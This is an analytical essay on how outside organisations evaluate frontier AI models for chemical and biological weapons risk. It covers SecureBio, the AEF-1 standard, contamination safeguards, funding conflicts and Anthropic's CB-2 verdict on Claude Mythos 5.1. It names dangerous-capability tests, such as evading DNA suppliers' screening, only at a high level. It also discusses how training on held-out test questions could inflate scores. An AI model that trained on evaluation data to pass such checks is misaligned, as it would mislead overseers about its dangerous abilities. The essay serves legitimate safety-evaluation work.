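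Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in October 2026, will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments, rather than on testing models, according to the government's text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The lab will be an independent non-profit that works closely with the government's health and defence laboratories.

The companies are contributing up to £200 million in kind. OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Credits cannot pay for bench space or volunteers, so of the headline £300 million, only the government's £100 million could fund a laboratory trial, and the government intends it for other work. The lab may still help evaluators by training people who understand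 both biology and AI, but it may also hire some of the few who already do. If it later tests OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, it will be assessing companies whose credits it relies on.

Canary, a joint project of RAND and METR, is closer to the ideal of a specialist and a generalist building tests together. According to RAND's *Canary*, it combines RAND's policy research with METR's skill in evaluating autonomous AI systems. The project includes biosecurity research and is funded mainly by philanthropy, through the Audacious Project.

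Specialists can also learn to do generalists' work. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio's AI team tripled in 2025, drawing on virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy. The division of labour is therefore best understood as a list of skills an evaluation team needs, whoever employs the people. Specialists will probably remain scarcer, since a virologist mostly can't move between hazards as a good engineer can. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of the decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, urges Anthropic to enlist more experts.

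### Specialists who write a test and then judge the model

SecureBio supplies tests to developers and also assesses their models before release. The web page *SecureBio*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists it as a co-developer of several of the automated tests behind the assessment of chemical and biological risk. In Frontier Model Forum's terms, SecureBio does two different jobs. *Supplementation* means adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A *robustness* assessment means checking the developer's conclusions with different methods. (METR's review of the survey is an example of the Forum's other category, *confirmation*, which examines the developer's own evidence and reasoning.)

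An organisation that supplies a developer's test and then uses the same test as the outside assessor gives the developer less protection than it seems to. Suppose two tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their blind spots are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is only 4% (0.2²). If the developer and the assessor use the same test, the chance stays at 20%, although the public sees two reassuring results. The assessor may also be slow to notice that its own test has become too easy or was never relevant.

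There is a risk of contamination too, because a developer that has the questions could train on them, deliberately or by accident.

SecureBio has published the rules it follows, which build on the AEF-1 Standard. The AI Evaluator Forum, of which SecureBio is a member, created that standard for organisations that assess AI models. SecureBio explains its compliance under five headings.

| Heading in AEF-1 | What SecureBio does |
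|---|---|
| Access and resources | Tests a version close to the one for release, requests one without safety filters or safety training, and states publicly if its access was insufficient |
| Conflicts of interest | Sometimes accepts money to cover costs, discloses it, and never makes it conditional on the results |
| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its own methods and controls what its public reports conclude |
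| Transparency | Discloses the tests, tools, settings, results and period of access |
| Sensitive information | Withholds hazardous material, and says whether the omissions affect its conclusions |

Developers see SecureBio's reports in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that the company cannot quote SecureBio out of context. SecureBio also corrects its reports when it finds errors.

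SecureBio also takes several steps to guard against contamination. Its contracts forbid developers to train on its evaluations. It does not give developers the solutions to the private tests it runs for them, and it reports only summary scores, so they cannot work out which tasks to improve. It puts marker text in its files to help detect leaks, and regularly compares models' scores on the shared tasks with their scores on a private holdout.

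These are strong rules, but a small holdout can detect only large leaks. Suppose a model scores 60% on 200 shared questions and the holdout has 50 questions of the same difficulty. The margin of error on the difference between the two scores is

1.96 × √(0.24/200 + 0.24/50) ≈ 0.15,

where 0.24 is 0.6 × 0.4. A gap of less than about 15 points could therefore be chance. A model that had memorised a fifth of the answers would gain only about 8 points. SecureBio can do better by comparing companies, since the same 50 questions are about equally hard for all of their models, and one model with an unusually large gap would stand out.

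A holdout also doesn't protect against blind spots, because the same people wrote it with the same threat model in mind. The remedy is to have somebody else write part of the assessment. A developer that uses SecureBio's tests internally could ask another specialist to assess the model, or ask SecureBio to use tasks that the developer has never run. SecureBio has promised to disclose which of its evaluations are private, shared or public, so readers will be able to see how much of an assessment repeats the developer's own tests.

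### Access and money

An outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The developer decides how long the evaluator gets, whether it can have a version without refusals, and how much computing power it can use. AEF-1 addresses these limits through disclosure. An evaluator that had three days and a model that refused half the tasks can say so, and a careful reader will then give a low score little weight. But disclosure does not produce the missing data, and an evaluator that complains loudly may worry that the developer won't invite it back.

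Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a government institute negotiate access on behalf of third parties. This seems the most promising remedy available, since a company would find it harder to drop an evaluator that a government had chosen. The institute would also learn which contracts exist and whether they cover the right risks. The arrangement would not help evaluators in countries that have no such institute or where companies can ignore it.

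Money creates a similar problem. SecureBio's rule against payments that depend on results removes the most direct incentive to favour the developer, but an organisation that needs another contract next year still has a reason to please its client. METR is funded by donations and discloses any conflicts it cannot avoid, but it accepts model access and free usage from the developers it assesses. A non-profit that had to pay the public price for thousands of long agent runs would probably run fewer, which would make its results less precise.

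Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help set up. An evaluator could then criticise one company without losing all its income. But the Forum is an association of those companies, and they share an interest in avoiding evaluators who are hard on all of them, so people from outside the industry would need to choose who gets the money. Philanthropic funding, such as Canary's, avoids this conflict of interest, but according to the plan it is too unpredictable and too small to support enough evaluators.

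AEF-1 also relies on evaluators to police themselves. SecureBio helped write the standard and reports on its own compliance. That is much better than having no rules, and critics can check SecureBio's conduct against its published commitments. A public body could go further by accrediting evaluators after reviewing their internal governance, which is another of Thurnherr and colleagues' suggestions. The reviewers would need access to confidential contracts, because the most important conflicts of interest may be in them.

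### Gaps and duplicated work

When several organisations each take one part of an evaluation, nobody may be responsible for mistakes made at the handovers. A biologist might write a task that relies on a particular database, and an engineer might block the database for security without realising this. The best protection is to make one person responsible for the whole evaluation, from the threat model to the published conclusion, with the authority to demand another run. That person should also run a rehearsal with a harmless task, in which the biologist reads some transcripts and the engineer attempts some of the biology.

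The gaps between hazards are larger. SecureBio, Active Site and RAND work on biological risk, but nobody has published a chemical equivalent of ABC-Bench, and there is almost no public testing for radiological risk. Specialist organisations choose their own subjects, so adding more of them will not necessarily fill these gaps. The five headings of AEF-1 cover how an evaluator does an assessment but do not require anyone to do one. A government institute or a large funder would have to commission the missing tests.

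Duplicated work is a smaller problem, and some of it is useful. AISI says it prefers areas where government expertise adds something and where others are not already doing the same work. That is reasonable for writing tests, since another good virology test might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but less so for rerunning them, which costs far less and catches errors such as the web search that OpenAI left on when it tested GPT-6 Astra. Frontier Model Forum suggests repeating tests whose results are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. Writing a second test is worth the extra cost when the first may measure the wrong thing, because rerunning the first would repeat the mistake.

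Governments could share more of this work across borders. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers third-party evaluators common guidance on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with leading AI companies could run the most critical evaluations for other countries, since they can most easily get close access to the models. A government that relied on a foreign institute would save money and need fewer scarce experts, but it might have to accept a conclusion about weapons risk without seeing the questions, the transcripts or the intelligence behind the threat model.

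## Turning test results into a risk decision

Before releasing a model, a developer may have scores from question tests and agentic tests, experts' ratings and sometimes the results of an uplift trial. These results can conflict, and someone has to decide whether the model has crossed each threshold. Anthropic evaluates several versions of a model during training, then judges the release candidate in light of the trend across those versions. It may skip expensive work such as uplift trials for a model that is not among its most capable, because the results are unlikely to change the decision.

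### Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI each set one threshold for the novice case and a higher one for the expert case. In Anthropic's names, "CB" stands for chemical and biological. The OpenAI definitions come from its 2025 framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | **CB-1:** significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, in making and using a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | **High:** meaningful help to novices with a basic relevant background in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
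| Higher threshold | **CB-2:** the model can replace the scarce, world-leading specialist a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon | **Critical:** the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |

The two lower thresholds are close to each other. The main difference is that OpenAI compares against a fixed year.

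The higher thresholds differ more. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a novel threat, and it reaches CB-2 if a team could use it to develop one without the rare expert they would otherwise need. A model can also reach Critical by automating the whole process, even for a known threat. The natural test for that would be an agentic evaluation with laboratory equipment, whereas CB-2 calls for a comparison with rare human experts. "Below Critical" and "below CB-2" are therefore different claims, and a reader can't use one company's rating to check the other's.

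### Ratings up to September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. They share the same weights, and Fable has stronger safeguards. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It gave the same rating to Mythos 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in July.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in that family as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the newer GPT-6 Astra announces a Critical rating for cybersecurity but gives no level for biology and chemistry.

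A developer can treat a model as having reached a threshold and apply safeguards as a precaution, as with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1, but the model is generally more capable than earlier models that already had this rating. Question tests and agentic evaluations are good enough for such a decision, because they only have to fail to rule the danger out. Deciding that a model has not reached the higher threshold requires evidence that it lacks an ability, which high automated scores cannot provide.

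Thresholds can also change between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet provide uplift to well-resourced groups producing novel weapons. In May, the company revised its expert threshold, CB-2, to require that a model could replace a scarce specialist, which is a stricter condition than giving significant help. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet kept it below CB-2, a judgement it called much less clear than for earlier models. Mythos 5 might have crossed the old threshold, though this is uncertain because Anthropic did not say in June that the uplift concerned novel weapons. Anyone comparing "below the threshold" findings in successive reports should check whether the threshold changed.

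### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1

For each automated test, Anthropic sets a score that it considers notable. Mythos 5.1 reached that score on four of the five rows below.

| Test | Kind | Result | Notable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Questions | 0.58 | At least 0.221, the experts' average |
| Two long virology tasks | Agentic | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Avoiding DNA suppliers' screening | Agentic | Met every criterion for 1 target in 10 | Met every criterion for all 10 |
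| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | Agentic | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people | Above the 75th percentile |
| Predicting whether altered shells of a harmless gene-therapy virus will assemble | Agentic | Better than ESM-2, a protein language model | Better than ESM-2 |

The first three rows concern CB-1 and the last two concern CB-2. The people in the RNA comparison came from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, and one of the model's eight runs beat the best of them at prediction. Anthropic plans to drop the screening test because its automatic marking may pass designs that would not work and fail some that would.

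Small score differences on these tests mean little. When Anthropic recently updated the software it uses to run VCT, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their ranking.

Anthropic regards the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient. On these scores alone, Mythos 5.1 would have looked close to CB-2, but Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached it, based mainly on what happened when people worked with the model.

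No expert red-teamer gave the model a 4, the rating for help comparable to a world-leading expert's. Biologists who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model equal or worse. The reviewers praised its planning and summaries of the literature, and considered most of the resulting scenarios feasible. Anthropic also asked its science fellows to attempt a design, and reviewers rated the fellows' plans only marginally feasible.

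Anthropic lists four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying:

- The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers found new, and tended to return to the same design however they prompted it.
- It accepted the user's framing of a problem and gave optimistic plans until someone challenged them.
- It sometimes misreported what published papers had found, although it almost never invented a citation.
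- It stated guesses as firm figures, and its plans ignored limits such as the available laboratory space.

Most of these weaknesses mean that someone on the team needs enough expertise to catch the model's mistakes. A team that needs a specialist to supervise the model has not replaced the specialist. This argument is reasonable, but it does not show that the supervisor has to be one of the world's leading experts. The team in Anthropic's threat model may already include people with recent doctorates, who could catch many errors themselves.

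A tabletop exercise run with Frontier Design Group produced contrary evidence. Five teams, each pairing biologists with experts in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the teams had plant-disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario. Five plans are too few for a firm conclusion, and the specialists were not necessarily world-leading. Still, this exercise is the closest match to the CB-2 question, and its result fits the verdict least well.

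None of this human evidence includes a group working without the model. The experts' "uplift" ratings are opinions about how much the model helped. Seven of the nine tabletop participants thought their task would have been impossible without it, but that is also an opinion.

The red-teamers also used an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic suspects that the four weaknesses were worse in this version than in the final model, and reports that better prompts and scaffolds partly corrected them. Both points suggest that the red-teaming underestimated what a determined team could get from Mythos 5.1. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference between versions modestly reduces its confidence.

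It dealt with this uncertainty by keeping the wider biological restrictions it had introduced for Mythos 5. The public gets Fable 5.1, which blocks much advanced biology, and only vetted users can use the more permissive Mythos 5.1. This is sensible when a verdict is close, because protecting the public doesn't depend on getting the label exactly right.

### An outside review

An outside review of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 is unlikely to have reached CB-2. It objected to how much the verdict depended on a few people, how much computing the model got in one test, and the lack of an independent check.

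On the first point, the review noted that the expert panel may have had fewer than ten members, of whom three were chemists. None of the three gave a top rating, but by the same calculation as for a model that fails every run, up to 63% of all suitable chemists could still give one (1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63). To bring that figure below 10%, Anthropic would need the same result from 29 chemists, which may be more than any developer can recruit for such sensitive work.

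A panel of three reviewers is much better at showing that a danger exists than at ruling one out. If one chemist shows that the model supplied an insight that only a handful of people in the world could have offered, the other two ratings hardly matter. The median rating is a poor summary of such a panel because an attacker only needs to be as good at using the model as the most successful reviewer.

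The three chemists also disagreed sharply, with one giving the model a 0. They may have judged the same quality of help differently, or one may have received much worse help. Anthropic could find out which with little extra work by having each chemist rate the others' transcripts.

The objection about computing concerns the RNA task, on which people could spend two to three hours. Anthropic gave the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The review priced the tokens at $50 and a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the model had between a tenth and half of the resources the people had. At those prices, the gap would be larger if the people used all their time, which would cost $300 to $750, or six to fifteen times as much as the tokens. Counting the processor and any people who finished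 early would narrow the gap.

Anthropic also ran a version with more resources, which the review does not discuss. The model got 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens, and eight scored reports on an older model's attempts. It improved on every measure. This suggests that the standard run did not reach the model's limit, but Anthropic changed the budget and the background material together, so it is unclear which change helped. Running the original task at several budgets would show whether the larger budget helped. OpenAI already does something similar for GPT-5.6 by showing how scores change with the amount of reasoning.

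A higher RNA score would probably not have changed the verdict, since Anthropic says that success on the task is not enough for CB-2. Poor elicitation in the red-teaming would matter more, because the red-teaming results decided the verdict. Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone, even for researchers with long experience of language models.

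The third objection is that no outside organisation checked the conclusion. The gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics helped create the two CB-2 tests and marked the RNA task, and Frontier Design Group worked on the tabletop exercise, but supplying or marking a test is different from judging whether all the evidence supports the verdict. METR tested the model's ability to automate AI research, but the review found no comparable outside assessment of chemical and biological risk. The review proposed that an assessor see all the unpublished data, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion, as SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

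Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. The request for an outside assessor seems the strongest of the three, because it would also help with the other two. An assessor who could read the transcripts could judge whether the chemists had used the model well, and could ask for another run with a larger budget.

### Why scores for separate steps do not add up to a risk

OpenAI observes that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and each test usually covers only one of them. The chance of completing the chain depends heavily on what happens between the steps, so multiplying the test scores is not enough to estimate it.

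Suppose that restoring an old radio takes five steps, and a model succeeds at each one 80% of the time in separate tests. If the steps are independent and the user gets one attempt at each, the chance of finishing is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

Now suppose that the user notices every failure and can make up to three attempts at each step. The chance of getting past a step is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, and the chance of finishing is

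0.992⁵ ≈ 96%.

The five test scores are the same in both cases. If a user notices only half of the failures, the result is between the two cases: each attempt has a 10% chance of failing visibly, so the chance of getting past a step is 0.8 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.1²) = 88.8%.

| Attempts allowed per step | Failures the user notices | Chance of finishing five steps |
|---|---|---|
| One | Irrelevant | 33% |
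| Up to three | Half | 55% |
| Up to three | All | 96% |

By comparison, a better model that scored 85% on every step would finish 44% of the time with one attempt at each. Noticing mistakes can therefore matter more than scoring several points higher on every test. In Anthropic's red-teaming, users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its hidden errors, while others carried them forward. So with the same model, an expert could finish about 96% of the time and a beginner closer to 33%.

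The steps may not be independent either. If 100 people each attempt all five steps once and the same 20 fail every step, 80 finish, but if a different 20 fail at each step, nobody does. So if the success rate is 80% on each step, the overall rate could be anywhere from zero to 80%. In the 2025 laboratory trial, more people finished the core sequence than multiplying the success rates for each step predicted.

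A single untested step can affect the overall chance of success more than all the tested steps combined. If the radio also needs a rare part that only 5% of people can find, even the user with a 96% chance of completing the tested steps will finish less than 5% of the time. In weapons tests, the untested steps are mostly physical, so an agentic score can rise a lot without changing the overall chance much. If a model made a physical step easier, the scores might not reflect it.

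The value of the model's help also depends on how likely the other steps are to succeed. Suppose a model raises the chance of success at one step from 10% to 80%. If the other four steps each succeed 80% of the time, the overall chance rises from 4% to 33%. If one of those four instead succeeds only 1% of the time, the overall chance rises from about 0.05% to 0.4%. The model multiplies the overall chance by eight in both cases, but the gain is 29 percentage points in the first and about a third of a point in the second.

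OpenAI places safeguards along the whole chain of steps in an attack, so that an attacker who gets help with one step should still be stopped at a later one. If each of five safeguards independently stops half of all attackers, only about 3% get past all five. But if whatever defeats one safeguard defeats them all, half of the attackers get through. A report that gives the number of safeguards should therefore also state how likely they are to fail together.

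Even a correct estimate for the whole chain doesn't settle what to compare it with. In its risk reports, Anthropic considers both the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The second matters because, as with uplift, each new model may seem to add little while the total risk keeps growing.

### What to demand of a report

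A reader usually has only the developer's published report to go on. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts, is a useful checklist for assessing that report. It covers the test's relevance to a threat, how it was built and marked, elicitation, the model's results, the human comparison, and the interpretation. The table applies some of STREAM's requirements to the Mythos 5.1 report. STREAM's main checklist is for benchmarks, so using it on red-teaming goes slightly beyond its intended use.

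| What to look for | What Anthropic reports for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Results that would rule the danger in or out | A notable score for each automated test, but no statement of which expert ratings would have meant CB-2 |
| Model version and active safeguards | An earlier version without safeguards for red-teaming, and the final version for the automated CB-2 tests |
| Elicitation | Time and token limits for the automated CB-2 tests |
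| Number of runs | Eight per model in each condition of the automated CB-2 tests |
| Human comparison | 57 people on the RNA task, none on the gene-therapy task |
| Disagreements over the results | The chemist who gave a 0, alongside the two higher ratings |
| Predictions of near-term performance | None in the chemical and biological section |
| Time allowed to interpret results before release | None in the chemical and biological section |

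The report is fairly open, but its most serious omission is in the first row. Every model has weaknesses, so a developer that looks for disqualifying ones after seeing the results will nearly always find some. Anthropic named two for Mythos 5 and added two more for Mythos 5.1. All of them may be real, but the case would be stronger if the company had written down beforehand what would count as CB-2, such as a top rating from a stated number of experts. STREAM asks developers to state such conditions and say whether they registered them in advance.

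McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation or the conclusions about risk, so a report can meet every requirement and still describe a bad test. Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) address this problem for agentic evaluations in biology in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*. They call these tests promising but sensitive to interpretation, because choices about how to define, design, run, score and document a test affect what its result implies about risk, and developers often leave those choices unstated.

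The Mythos 5.1 case has an example of each, none of which a policymaker could learn from the verdict "does not cross CB-2" alone. Defining CB-2 as replacing a specialist, rather than as giving significant help, made a negative verdict easier to reach. The design of the RNA task leaves out any knowledge of what the sequences do. Running that task with a larger budget and more background material gave higher scores. The screening test's scoring may reject designs that would work. Without documentation of the snapshot used in red-teaming, readers would not know that the final model may be better than the one the experts judged.

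Readers should also ask whether a test measures the skill it is named for. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a model can solve some tests on biological sequences with simple statistics, such as sequence length. Testers can check for this by giving the same task to a program that uses only those statistics, or by removing those statistical clues and seeing whether the model's score collapses. Anthropic's comparison with ESM-2 is useful but does not rule out this problem, because ESM-2 might benefit from the same clues.

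An average can hide the improvement that matters most. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each test-taker. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. If a model's ability rises from 2 to 3, its chance on an easy question (b = −1) rises only from 95% to 98%, but its chance on a hard one (b = 3) rises from 27% to 50%. On a test with 80 such easy questions and 20 hard ones, the average goes from about 82% to 89%, which looks like a routine improvement even though the model has nearly doubled its score on the hard questions.

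Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks in this field no longer provide information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. That link is unproven, but the possibility is a good reason to ask for separate results on the hardest tasks, and to be wary of a report that calls a new model's gains "modest" based on an average.

Some details that readers would want are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from it in the report. For Mythos 5.1, such a body could have stated in one page, without describing any scenarios, how many experts took part, whether their transcripts supported their ratings, and whether it would have reached the same verdict.
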